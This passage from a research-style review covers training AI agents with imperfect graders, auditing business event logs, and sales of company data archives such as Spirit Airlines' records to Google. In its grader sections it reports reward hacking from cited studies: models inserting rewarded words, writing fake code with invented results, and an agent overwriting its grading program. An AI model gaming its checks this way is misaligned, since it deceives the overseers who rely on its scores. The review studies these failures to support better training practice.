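The results follow the order of J, but training stopped after 1,410 steps, so nobody knows whether the noisy runs would have caught up. According to the model, they would not catch up if the developer also penalised departures from the original language model, as many do, because training would then settle at a level that depends on J.

The two graders with a J of 0.3 also gave different results. False positives probably did more harm because most answers were wrong at first. When 87% of answers are wrong, the signal calculated from the formula is more than twice as strong for the grader that makes only false negatives as for the other.

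### Evidence that moderate noise does little harm

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse all the test results for the model's group of answers. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems, using correct test results.

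With no errors, the models averaged 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. The average fell by less than 0.01 at error rates from 5% to 20%, by 0.014 at 25%, by 0.020 at 30%, and by much more at 40% and above. Each rate had three to six training runs.

The arithmetic of group averages explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every score in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, 80% of the updates push in the right direction and 20% in the wrong one, leaving 60% of the original signal on average.

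These results support a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing whole groups is also an unusually mild kind of error, and a real grader is more likely to misjudge single answers than to reverse a whole group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual answers, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. When they reversed 10% of individual test results, it fell to 0.854. They ran each of these experiments only twice.

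Tolerance of grading errors also varies between language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the scores for 40% of mathematics questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the scores were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

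### Evidence that wrong labels do real damage

A grader that checks answers against a key can work perfectly and still give wrong scores if the key is wrong. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model using its own wrong answers as the key and reported accuracy within 5% of that achieved by training on correct answers, which suggested that the quality of the key hardly mattered.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original grader had marked other correct answers wrong because of their format. They used a stronger language model to list all valid answers to each problem, compared these with the supposedly wrong ones using both a program and a model, and inspected samples by hand. This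 removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. In the final sample of 100, they found no remaining errors.

The model trained on the cleaned set of wrong answers had accuracy 9.0 points lower on one mathematics test than the model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. It also earned far more reward during training than the model trained on correct answers, because it already tended to give the wrong answers it was rewarded for.

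Few companies would train on an answer key with no correct answers, so the results with fewer wrong labels are more relevant. With 10% wrong labels, the average loss was 1.5 points, close to the losses in the Python experiments and within their margin of error.

The second experiment used mistakes that people had made in ordinary work. BIRD is a collection of questions about databases, each paired with a query that should retrieve the answer. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples at random. One researcher corrected them and another checked the corrections; 372 of the examples, or 62%, needed changes. Zhu and Kang then trained five language models on the original examples and, separately, on the corrected ones, and tested them on a different set that other people had corrected. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples.

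This is strong evidence for cleaning labels, because the two training sets contained the same questions. It is less informative about a log in which 5% of the entries are wrong.

An average error rate also does not show the difference between wrong keys and random noise. If 20% of questions have a wrong key, the grader rejects every correct answer to those questions, so its false-negative rate on them is 100% and J is zero or negative every time they appear. If scores are instead reversed at random for 20% of groups, J is 0.6 for every question, and later attempts can make up for earlier errors.

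### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the conflicting results come from studying different kinds of error. Random errors mainly slow learning. Wrong labels reduce accuracy gradually as their number grows. The worst outcomes come from exploitable errors, where the grader accepts wrong answers that have some feature the agent can learn to produce. They think whether the agent can find and repeat such an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

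Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect grader. Before this training, both models answered about 20% of the problems correctly.

| Fault in the grader | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
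| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The Qwen model scored about 3 points lower when its grader accepted half of all wrong answers at random. When the grader instead rewarded the use of a single word, the model lost its ability to do the task. Besides inserting the word, it began to write computer code that was never run, followed by an invented result.

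This failure cannot be predicted from J measured before training. If 5% of wrong answers contain the word at that point, the false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95, which looks excellent. But an answer with the word always scores 1, while an answer without it scores 1 only if it is correct, so the model learns to use the word more often. Once every answer contains it, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero, meaning the grader no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

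This is a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a loophole in the scoring without doing the intended task. The agent doesn't need to plan to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earned a high score, including behaviour that appeared by chance.

To find out which loopholes do most damage, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a grader that rewarded a different three-word phrase. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and how good the answers containing it were. They call the second measure the conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to answers with the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

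| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding phrases that usually accompanied good work stopped progress early, because every answer soon earned full marks. Rewarding a common phrase that accompanied bad work eventually led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. Rewarding a rarer phrase of this kind did little harm, because correct answers without the phrase replaced those that used it.

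A grader with a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the model ended up less accurate because a one-sided fault pushes every answer in the same direction.

These are deliberately simple faults in a simple task, but the same pattern appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with graders that had not been made faulty on purpose. One language model used as a grader tended to accept generic opening phrases, and 94% of the trained agent's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another grader, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

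### Persistent errors that stay small

Some graders accept the same wrong answers every time without doing much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied ordinary gaps in the tests for the collection of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used. Each problem comes with about three tests, and another project later wrote about 105 more per problem. Zhang trained a small language model with the original tests as the grader and again with the extra ones, keeping everything else the same, and repeated the comparison five times.

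The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points. But on new problems the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and Zhang could rule out a loss above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Two other small models also stayed within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

The model had written the same kinds of faulty program before training, and training did not make them more common. Each gap in the grader affected only one problem, so the model had no general trick to learn. But Zhang's main experiment lasted 400 steps and used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find gaps that these missed.

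The inflated score is a problem even when the model's ability is unaffected, because a company that judged its agent by the same tests would overrate the agent by about 8 points.

### Office software and a judge that sees one screenshot

Most office software has no test for whether a task is complete. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, therefore used a vision-capable language model to grade their agent, which operated a computer by clicking, typing and scrolling. At the end of each task, the grader used the instruction and the final screenshot to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

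They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to measure how often the judge was wrong. They then used the two error rates to correct each score:

corrected score = (score − FPR) / J

With rates of 20% and 10%, the reward for an acceptance becomes 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and the reward for a rejection becomes −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. A correct result then earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0, as they would under a perfect judge. The table shows success rates on a separate benchmark for each operating system.

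| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw scores | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected scores | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw scores | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected scores | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Training on the raw scores helped in every case, so a judge with a partial view can still be useful. The benefit of the correction is less certain. For a single operating system, the correction replaces every 1 with one number and every 0 with another, which leaves the order of good and bad attempts unchanged. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change should make no difference in expectation, although it can affect the stability of training. The correction could matter more for the shared agent, because the judge's error rates differ between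 operating systems. But the average gain was smaller for the shared agent (1.6 points) than for the separate ones (5.1 points). The paper gives no error bars, so part of the gain may come from chance or from the size of the training steps.

They also assume that the judge's error rates stay fixed while the agent changes. An invoice agent might learn to finish on a screen that reads "Saved" after entering the wrong bank account. A judge that sees only the last screen would accept this, and the error rates from before training would no longer apply.

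### Correcting the scores

Other correction methods have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that a method by Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second grader. When the first grader rejected correct answers in certain formats, the method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real graders, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

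Zhu and Kang tested the same method on mathematics problems with half the keys wrong and gave it the true error rates, which a company would not know. The method, which relies on average error rates and can't identify which keys are wrong, gave no consistent improvement. On the database questions, models trained with it on the original examples remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected ones.

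According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested these corrections against an exploitable error. The formula above would be a poor defence because it divides by J. If the developer measures J as 0.95 before training, the formula barely changes the scores, and it does not adjust as J falls towards zero.

### Cleaning the labels and tests

Cleaning the data has the most direct support, since correcting the database examples raised accuracy for all five models. Each example took two people to correct, which is practical for 600 examples but expensive for a log with millions of rows.

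An audit before training can show which tests to repair first. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which problems would later produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false reward. The extra tests are an imperfect standard, though. Zhang confirmed real bugs in only about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed them.

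Examples that a model copies before it starts practising need checking too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the grader. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of practice, and their real performance collapsed. A process log with a few successful shortcuts could have the same effect on an agent that starts by copying it.

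### Choosing a better grader

A stronger grader can greatly improve the trained agent's performance. In the Python experiments, Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the agent's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, its best score was 0.704, and the agent's score later fell while the scores the grader gave kept rising. Each result comes from a single run.

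The most expensive grader isn't always necessary. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, using a grader that checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria. Three leading language models then scored the final results. On average, models trained with an inexpensive grader, Gemma 4 26B, scored within about 1 point of those trained with the best grader, and the grading cost 98.8% less than it would have with the leading models.

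A grader's agreement with the leading models did not reliably predict how well it would train an agent. On difficult medical questions, Gemma's agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it produced one of the best agents. When Qwen3 8B graded a copy of itself, its agreement was also about 0.76, but the trained agent scored lower than it had before training. Very low agreement was still a warning sign, as a grader with a score of 0.54 left the smallest agent well below its starting point.

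The researchers did not test whether agents could exploit these graders. Language models also produced the final scores, so those scores could have the same weaknesses. Two human experts found no errors in 50 of one leading model's judgements, but that is a small sample.

A grader that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers may even be easier to exploit. Egashira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which language-model graders were more accurate than fixed rules on existing mathematics answers, but easier to exploit in training. Retraining a grader on known tricks helps only partly. Gupta and Joshi describe one case in which retraining stopped all eight earlier collapses from recurring, but a new search found tricks that still worked 9 to 31% of the time.

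A developer can also use a trusted grader for some training steps. In the arithmetic experiments, using the perfect grader at every tenth step largely repaired the damage from rewarding "Certainly" or near misses. Rewarding "python" still led to collapse unless the perfect grader graded every second step. With 256 answers per step and 500 steps, this requires 12,800 trusted judgements in the milder cases and 64,000 in the worst, far too many for most companies to obtain from their own experts.

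### How far the results carry over to office work

Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained an agent, of which 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics. The reliance on Qwen matters because one Qwen mathematics model improved by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but the model may have already seen the test problems. A Qwen model that improves under a noisy grader may therefore have learned little from the grader, like the simulated robots that ran well on reversed rewards.

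Office work also tends to require graders that make the more dangerous kind of error, accepting wrong answers. On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model judging the same test rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. No fixed rule can check whether a reply to a supplier is reasonable, so a company will usually need a language model as the judge. Whether its false positives do serious harm depends on whether an agent can learn to trigger them.

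Mistakes in an invoice log tend to cluster around one supplier or clerk, unlike the errors in the mathematics answer keys, which are independent of one another. The results on random noise therefore offer little reassurance about training on such logs, and the database experiment is a better guide.

A more accurate grader does not help if it checks the wrong things. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on medical answers in which a strong grader applied its list of criteria reliably. Judges who did not see the list still preferred the untrained model's answer to the trained model's on 78% of the questions. An invoice agent could likewise satisfy every item on a checklist that omits duplicate payments.

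Finally, an office agent may be able to change the records that determine its score. In one programming experiment in the review, an agent that could overwrite its grading program did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its solutions were correct. An invoice agent has a similar opportunity if the company rewards it for cases without an open dispute and lets it close disputes.

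## Audits of enterprise logs and their origins

Researchers who corrupt a simulated log know which records they changed, but anyone using a company's own log has to find the errors first. Most research on finding these errors comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs and measures business processes from event logs.

### Defects that recur in real logs

*Event Log Imperfection Patterns* (Suriadi, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes 11 defects that different analysts found in different logs. Three concern timestamps, four concern how events are split up or attached to cases, and four concern the names of activities. Process-mining software and Q-learning both produce a result from any log they can read, so neither warns users of these defects.

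One timestamp defect is form-based event capture, in which the system stamps every entry in a form with the time the clerk saves it. Suppose a clerk spends an hour filling in a form while checking the delivery, comparing the price and then approving the invoice, and the log gives all three steps the time 10:12. If the program that prepares the training data breaks ties alphabetically, "approve" comes first. The state before the approval then contains no delivery check, so the agent may learn to approve invoices without one. Fischer, Goel and colleagues, in *Enhancing Event Log Quality*, warn that inaccurate or incomplete timestamps can put activities in the wrong order.

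Missing case numbers, a defect called the elusive case, can corrupt the reward. In the earlier invoice example, an undisputed payment earned 10 points and a payment that the company later clawed back lost 50. Suppose clerks approve 100 invoices without a hold and the company claws back 10 of the payments, for an average of 4 points per invoice. If eight of the ten clawbacks have no case number, those eight invoices look undisputed and the calculated average rises to 8.8. This exceeds the 8 points for holding an invoice first, so the agent stops holding invoices.

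Synonymous labels split one action into several. Suppose four branches record the same step as "hold", "park", "query" and "pend". If all 400 records were under one name, the pessimistic rule described earlier would subtract 0.08 from the action's average of 0.70, for a score of 0.62. With 100 records under each of four names, the rule subtracts 0.17, and each name scores only 0.53. The agent then chooses a worse action that has 400 records and an average of 0.65, because that action scores 0.57.

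Homonymous labels give different activities the same name. If "review" means a glance in one branch and a full check in another, the agent averages the results of both and cannot learn that only the full check helps.

Analysts can merge or separate such labels only if they know what the staff meant. *ODIGOS Root Cause Data Quality* reports that cleaning usually depends on the analyst recognising the problem, and that accounts of log preparation tend to describe this work poorly. Two analysts could therefore turn the same raw records into different training sets, and a later user might not be able to tell why.

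### How common the defects are

Older log formats attach each event to a single case. But one delivery may belong to two orders and five invoices, so newer formats link an event to every order, invoice or customer it involves. These links can also be missing or wrong. *Object-centric event-data imperfection patterns* (Sadeghianasl, Wynn and colleagues, 2026) describes eight defects that affect the links or the objects they connect.

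In one example, hospital staff run laboratory tests in intensive care, but the system links the tests to the patient's earlier emergency visit. If an agent were trained on the intensive-care records, its data would show a patient who waited a long time for a specialist without any tests.

Sadeghianasl and colleagues also measured the problem in a public log of travel requests and permits, where two tables should have contained the same links. Of 2,064 links in one table, 126 (6.1%) were missing from the other. In another 1,874 instances, the tables paired the same permit with different requests. The researchers assumed that one table was correct, and they think much of the disagreement arose because the tables date from different times. The figures therefore reflect disagreement between two official records of the same process more than an error rate.

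An audit of ten real datasets found objects with wrong attributes in three and events with a missing link in two. The same study surveyed 24 process-mining experts in early 2023, 21 of them academics. For each of the eight defects, at least 18 experts had seen it, and on average 26% saw it regularly or frequently. These results show that the defects are widespread, but a survey of this kind cannot measure the share of rows they affect, which a developer also needs to know.

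Automatic checks find some defects much more reliably than others. When Sadeghianasl and colleagues planted errors in a bank's loan log, their program found every missing link, and 95% of its alarms were correct. It also found 81% of the planted duplicate records, but only 13% of those alarms were correct, because many genuine loan applications looked alike. Confirming a real duplicate requires someone who knows whether two records describe the same thing. The researchers could ask the organisations' staff about the private logs, but had no one to ask about the public ones.

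### Rare decisions in a large log

Even if every row is correct, the log may have too few examples of some decisions. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) measured this in the paint manufacturer's purchasing log, which has about 1.34 million steps that are followed by another step. They treated the next recorded activity as the action and tried three definitions of the state.

Their measure, blind mass, is the share of logged decisions that belong to rarely seen state–action pairs:

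B(τ) = (1/N) × the sum of N(s, a) over all pairs with N(s, a) < τ

Here N(s, a) is the number of times action a followed state s, N is the total number of decisions, and τ is the number of examples the auditor considers sufficient. If 300 of 10,000 decisions belong to state-action pairs that each occur fewer than 50 times, the blind mass at a threshold of 50 is 3%. The same calculation for states alone ignores which action the staff chose.

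| What the state contains | States | State–action pairs | Blind mass of states, τ = 1,000 | Blind mass of pairs, τ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last activity | 42 | 498 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Also item type and whether the invoice check relies on a goods receipt | 190 | 1,217 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Also amount band and whether a person or software acted | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

With the fullest state, about 168,000 decisions belonged to state-action pairs with fewer than 1,000 examples. A developer who checked only the states would have found about a third as many. Leaving the context out of the state would improve the figures but produce a worse agent, one that treats a small order like a very large one.

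How worrying 12.5% is depends on the threshold the auditor chooses. At 200 examples the blind mass of pairs is 4.6%, and at 50 it is 1.7%. A thousand examples are plenty for estimating an average result but, as with the clerks' shortcut, too few to rule out a rare accident. Pal and Bhattacharya also calculated a version that gives more weight to large amounts and to steps such as price changes and cancellations. It came to 5.1% at the 1,000-example threshold.

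Blind mass uses the staff's own frequencies, so an action that nobody took adds nothing to it. An agent that departs from past practice to improve on it could therefore choose poorly covered actions much more often than 12.5% of the time. The concentrability coefficient, by contrast, compares the log with the policy that the company wants to use.

### Which steps an agent could take alone

Pal and Bhattacharya next set a rule for handing steps to a person. A step goes to a person if its state has fewer than 50 records, if the amounts involved are too large, or if staff did too many different things in that state. They measured this variety with entropy:

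H(s) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of records in state s in which action a came next. If staff always did the same thing, the entropy is 0. Two equally common next steps give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

With a limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of steps in the full log qualified for automation, but only 49.6% of cases consisted entirely of such steps. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. Because a single step that needs a person disqualifies the whole case, most steps in a process can qualify for automation while nearly every case still needs a person.

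A few common situations account for much of the jump between the two limits. In later cases, 33 states had an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits. They made up 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them. Most of them centred on creating an order or recording a delivery or invoice.

The next step varied most in situations involving approvals and exceptions. After a change of approval for one type of high-value item, the entropy of the next step was 3.07 bits, about the same as if eight next steps were equally common. A company might want help most with these cases, but the agent has the least consistent examples to learn from in the log.

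The researchers counted which steps came next in the first 80% of cases and tested the results on the last 20%. Their simulated agent chose the most common past action in each state and passed the other steps to a person.

| Entropy limit | Automated steps that matched staff | Cases without an automated mismatch, with human help | Cases finished unaided without a mismatch | Human decisions per case |
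|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

At 2 bits, the rule left 42.3% of the later cases entirely to the agent. The agent matched the staff at every step in only 38% of those, or 16.1% of all the later cases, as shown in the table. This agent was very simple, and one that could read the invoice and the supplier's emails might match the staff more often.

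Forecasts based on the older cases were fairly close to these results. With a limit of 2 bits, the forecast was that 67.5% of automated steps would match, and 63.7% did. The average gap over the range of limits was 3.4 percentage points. A company could therefore roughly estimate how predictable its process is before it buys or trains an agent.

It could also estimate the cost of supervision. If a human decision costs €5 and an automated one €0.10, raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits avoids 1.12 human decisions per case and saves about €5.50. But it also raises the share of cases with at least one mismatch from 44.4% to 54.8%, so the higher limit saves money only if each additional mismatched case costs the company less than about €53.

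### When a match is not a success

That estimate counts mismatches as mistakes, though they may not be. If staff sometimes record the delivery before the invoice and sometimes after it, an agent that chooses the more common order will often differ from them without doing any harm. The test also counts a decision as wrong even if it is better than the clerk's.

An action that matches the log can be wrong too. If clerks regularly paid duplicate invoices, an agent that did the same would score perfectly on those steps. The test also assumes that a person handles every escalated step correctly.

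Like the customers' steps in the loan log, some of the "actions" were not decisions. Staff can record a delivery only after the supplier has made it, so an agent that correctly names "record goods receipt" as the next step has made a prediction rather than a decision.

Finally, the test did not simulate the consequences of the agent's choices. When a choice differed from the recorded step, the test went back to the recorded history, and the agent chose its next step from there. In a working system, a wrong payment block might delay the payment, annoy the supplier and lead to a situation that the log does not contain. Pal and Bhattacharya do not present their test as a substitute for trying the agent in operation. The 63.7% is best read as a measure of how predictable the staff were.

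### The trade in workplace archives

A company that audits its own log can ask the clerks what an entry means. But developers increasingly train agents on the records of other firms, including some that no longer exist, and the clerks who made those entries may be hard to reach.

SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, began selling their code and workplace messages in April 2026. MIT Technology Review reported that the service had handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder received about $25,000 for his company's code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its files and messages. SimpleClosure's website lists AI laboratories and builders of reinforcement-learning environments among the buyers.

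Some companies have offered larger sums. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a startup that had just announced its sale to another company. The Chinese news agency 财联社, in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), reported that Warmly's founder refused. WIRED saw brokers' pitches that mentioned fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). These figures show what brokers think will attract a seller, not the prices of completed sales.

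Buyers want to see how people get work done across several systems. In an example from 财联社, a support ticket records that an employee can't log in, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email gives the solution, and the code archive contains the fix. Developers can turn these records into what Gizmodo and others call a reinforcement-learning gym, a simulated workplace where an agent practises office tasks.

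Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a simulated holding company for training agents, said that developers need the noise of real workplaces to test their models accurately, according to an extract in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. This is plausible for the documents an agent has to read, because an agent that has practised only on tidy inboxes may fail in an untidy one. But if the record of how a task ended is also disordered, the grader may reward the wrong result.

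Buyers have published no evidence that the archives make better agents. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review noted that no company had released a test comparing real workplace data with alternatives. High prices show that developers expect the data to help, and they may have private results. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the benefit data from an invented company would provide at lower cost.

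### Google and the records of Spirit Airlines

The data sale with the most detailed public record is by Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Court papers from its bankruptcy describe what it sold and on what terms. On 14 August, Spirit chose Google's $10 million bid over Mercor's $7.5 million bid, according to filings reported by PPC Land (2026). Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, after Google had accepted further restrictions, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). Google has said it intends to use the data to train AI models.

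The August schedule listed 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams records, 667,563 technical support tickets and 851,590 invoices. It also included about 30 million lines of code with their change history, and maintenance, fuel, crew and payroll records.

Reports differ even on the number of emails. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a November court filing that put it at about 1.9 billion, 19 times the August figure. Smalley's report three days later still gave 100 million.

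Google bought the records "as is". Spirit promised it owned them and had the authority to sell them, but both draft contracts excluded any warranty that they were accurate or complete. If half the delivery times in the maintenance records turned out to be wrong, Google would have no claim under those terms unless Spirit had committed fraud.

The terms and the schedule give reasons to expect particular gaps, but nothing in these papers shows that the records are biased or that an agent trained on them would behave badly.

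### Gaps that the sale could create

The August schedule included about 3 billion records of how the airline rebooked passengers after disruptions. It excluded passengers' complaints to the Department of Transportation, survey responses, support chats and call recordings. A developer could use these records to train an agent that rebooks passengers cheaply, but would have little information about which rebookings left people stranded or angry. A reward formula based on the archive alone would tend to leave out those harms.

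The November terms remove more evidence of failure. Smalley reports that Google agreed to exclude employees' medical data, drug test results, and safety and disciplinary records. There are good privacy reasons for this, but an agent may then train on messages containing thousands of examples of a shortcut without any record of the disciplinary action that followed.

The systems also cover different periods. The emails in the August schedule go back to 2018, but the records of Spirit's own flights begin in April 2023. For delays before then, an agent could read staff discussing what to do but could not learn the outcome from the flight records.

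Spirit filed for bankruptcy in August 2025, and most of its ten months of base-fare records come after the filing. Those prices may reflect a need for cash that a healthy airline would not have. The rest of the archive can still be useful, since mechanics at a bankrupt airline can still order the right parts. Even records of bad decisions can be useful if the outcomes are recorded accurately, as they were in the scheduling experiments.

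Messages are a poor substitute for a full log. *WISE-Flow* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many customer service failures consist of doing things in the wrong order or skipping a necessary earlier step. Often only the software's response reveals the failure, so a developer who has just the conversation may miss it. The same would be true of a startup's chat archive without its system records. An archive also lacks decisions that staff made by phone or in person, which can introduce confounding.

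Removing personal information can cause further data loss. If a program replaces every name with the word "employee", an agent can no longer detect when the same person requested and approved a payment, which is a common sign of fraud. Replacing each person's name with a unique code, used throughout the log, preserves this information.

The August contract required the process to preserve links between records, or "referential integrity across the data set". The flight attendants' union objected that someone could use those links to identify individuals or small groups, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. Members of Congress (2026) similarly warned that crew bases, employment histories and messages might together reveal a person's identity even after their name was removed. Both sides have a point, because the details that help an agent follow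 a task across systems also make people easier to identify.

Under the August terms, Google could choose the firm that removed the personal information, and Google paid for the work. The later agreement added an independent reviewer, who must examine that firm's assessment of the risk of identification before the firm can certify the data, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. The court filing also describes a process meant to preserve links among the remaining records. The reviewer's reported task concerns privacy, so someone else would have to check whether the altered records still describe the airline's work correctly.

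### Keeping a record of provenance

Provenance records let a later user trace an entry to its source. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes a piece of data by linking it to the activity that produced it and the person or program responsible. For the held invoice in case 2041, a useful provenance record might contain the following:

| Item | Example entry | Mistake it helps to prevent |
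|---|---|---|
| Source | Invoice system, exported 2 June; paper invoices missing | Treating the log as the whole process |
| Actor | Clerk 17, a login that a nightly script also uses | Copying a script as if it were a person's judgement |
| Rule in force | Second signature above €50,000 | Taking a legal or company limit for a free choice |
| Time | Stamped when the clerk saved the form | Putting the steps in the wrong order |
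| Later changes | "Park" renamed "hold"; supplier's name replaced by a code | Mistaking a cleaning decision for original data |

Spirit's August schedule contains part of this information. It gives the source system, start date and number of records for many types of data, and includes a request for code changes with their authors and timestamps. A buyer can learn from it that the invoices come from the Coupa system and begin in January 2019, but would still need to find out which approval rules applied in 2021 and which entries came from scripts.

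Recording these facts as work happens usually takes little effort, because software can save the login, the rule version and the time with each row. Reconstructing them later takes a lot of work. A company that expects about 10% of a system's rows to be wrong, and wants to estimate the share to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, needs to check about 860 randomly chosen rows. At ten minutes each, that takes roughly 144 hours. Spirit's schedule listed at least 16 source systems, so checking all of them this way would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

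These checks would measure how many rows are wrong, but not why. Finding the reasons requires asking the people who made the entries, and a defunct company no longer employs them. A buyer could hire a few former staff as consultants before they forget how the systems worked, but this would add to the cost and might require names removed under the privacy terms.

Adding provenance details to the agent's state also reduces coverage. In the purchasing log, adding the amount band and the kind of actor nearly doubled the blind mass of pairs. A developer can avoid some of this loss by using details such as the export date only to select or correct records. It is harder to leave out whether a person or a script made an entry, because the same entry may reflect a person's careful judgement or a script's automatic default.

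## Policies learned from hospital and business records

Auditing a log for faults can't show whether a policy trained on it would do better than the staff. Trying the policy on patients or customers could harm them, so researchers first use off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a new policy would have performed. Its weaknesses are clearest in research on sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by infection, because several teams have tested different methods on the same hospital's records.

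### Scoring a policy nobody has tried

Importance weighting relies on the logged cases in which staff happened to act as the new policy would. It gives each case a weight, which is a product of one ratio per step:

w = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_log(a | s)

The top of the ratio is the probability that the new policy takes the logged action a in state s, and the bottom is the same probability for the logging policy. If there are N cases and R is the return of each, the estimated value of the new policy is

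V = (sum of w × R over all cases) / N

Suppose doctors choose the new policy's treatment half the time at each of ten steps. As in the earlier example, only about 1 in 1,024 histories then matches the policy at every step, so a log of 17,000 patients has about 17 matches. Each match has a weight of 1,024, and every other history has a weight of zero.

The number of matches also varies by chance. If 22 patients match and 18 of them survive, the formula gives a survival rate of 18 × 1,024 / 17,000, or 108%. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N, which gives 18/22, or 82%. But this estimate still comes from only 22 patients, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 95%.

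If doctors already make the new policy's choice nine times out of ten, about 5,900 of the 17,000 histories match the policy. Importance weighting therefore works much better for evaluating small changes in practice than large ones.

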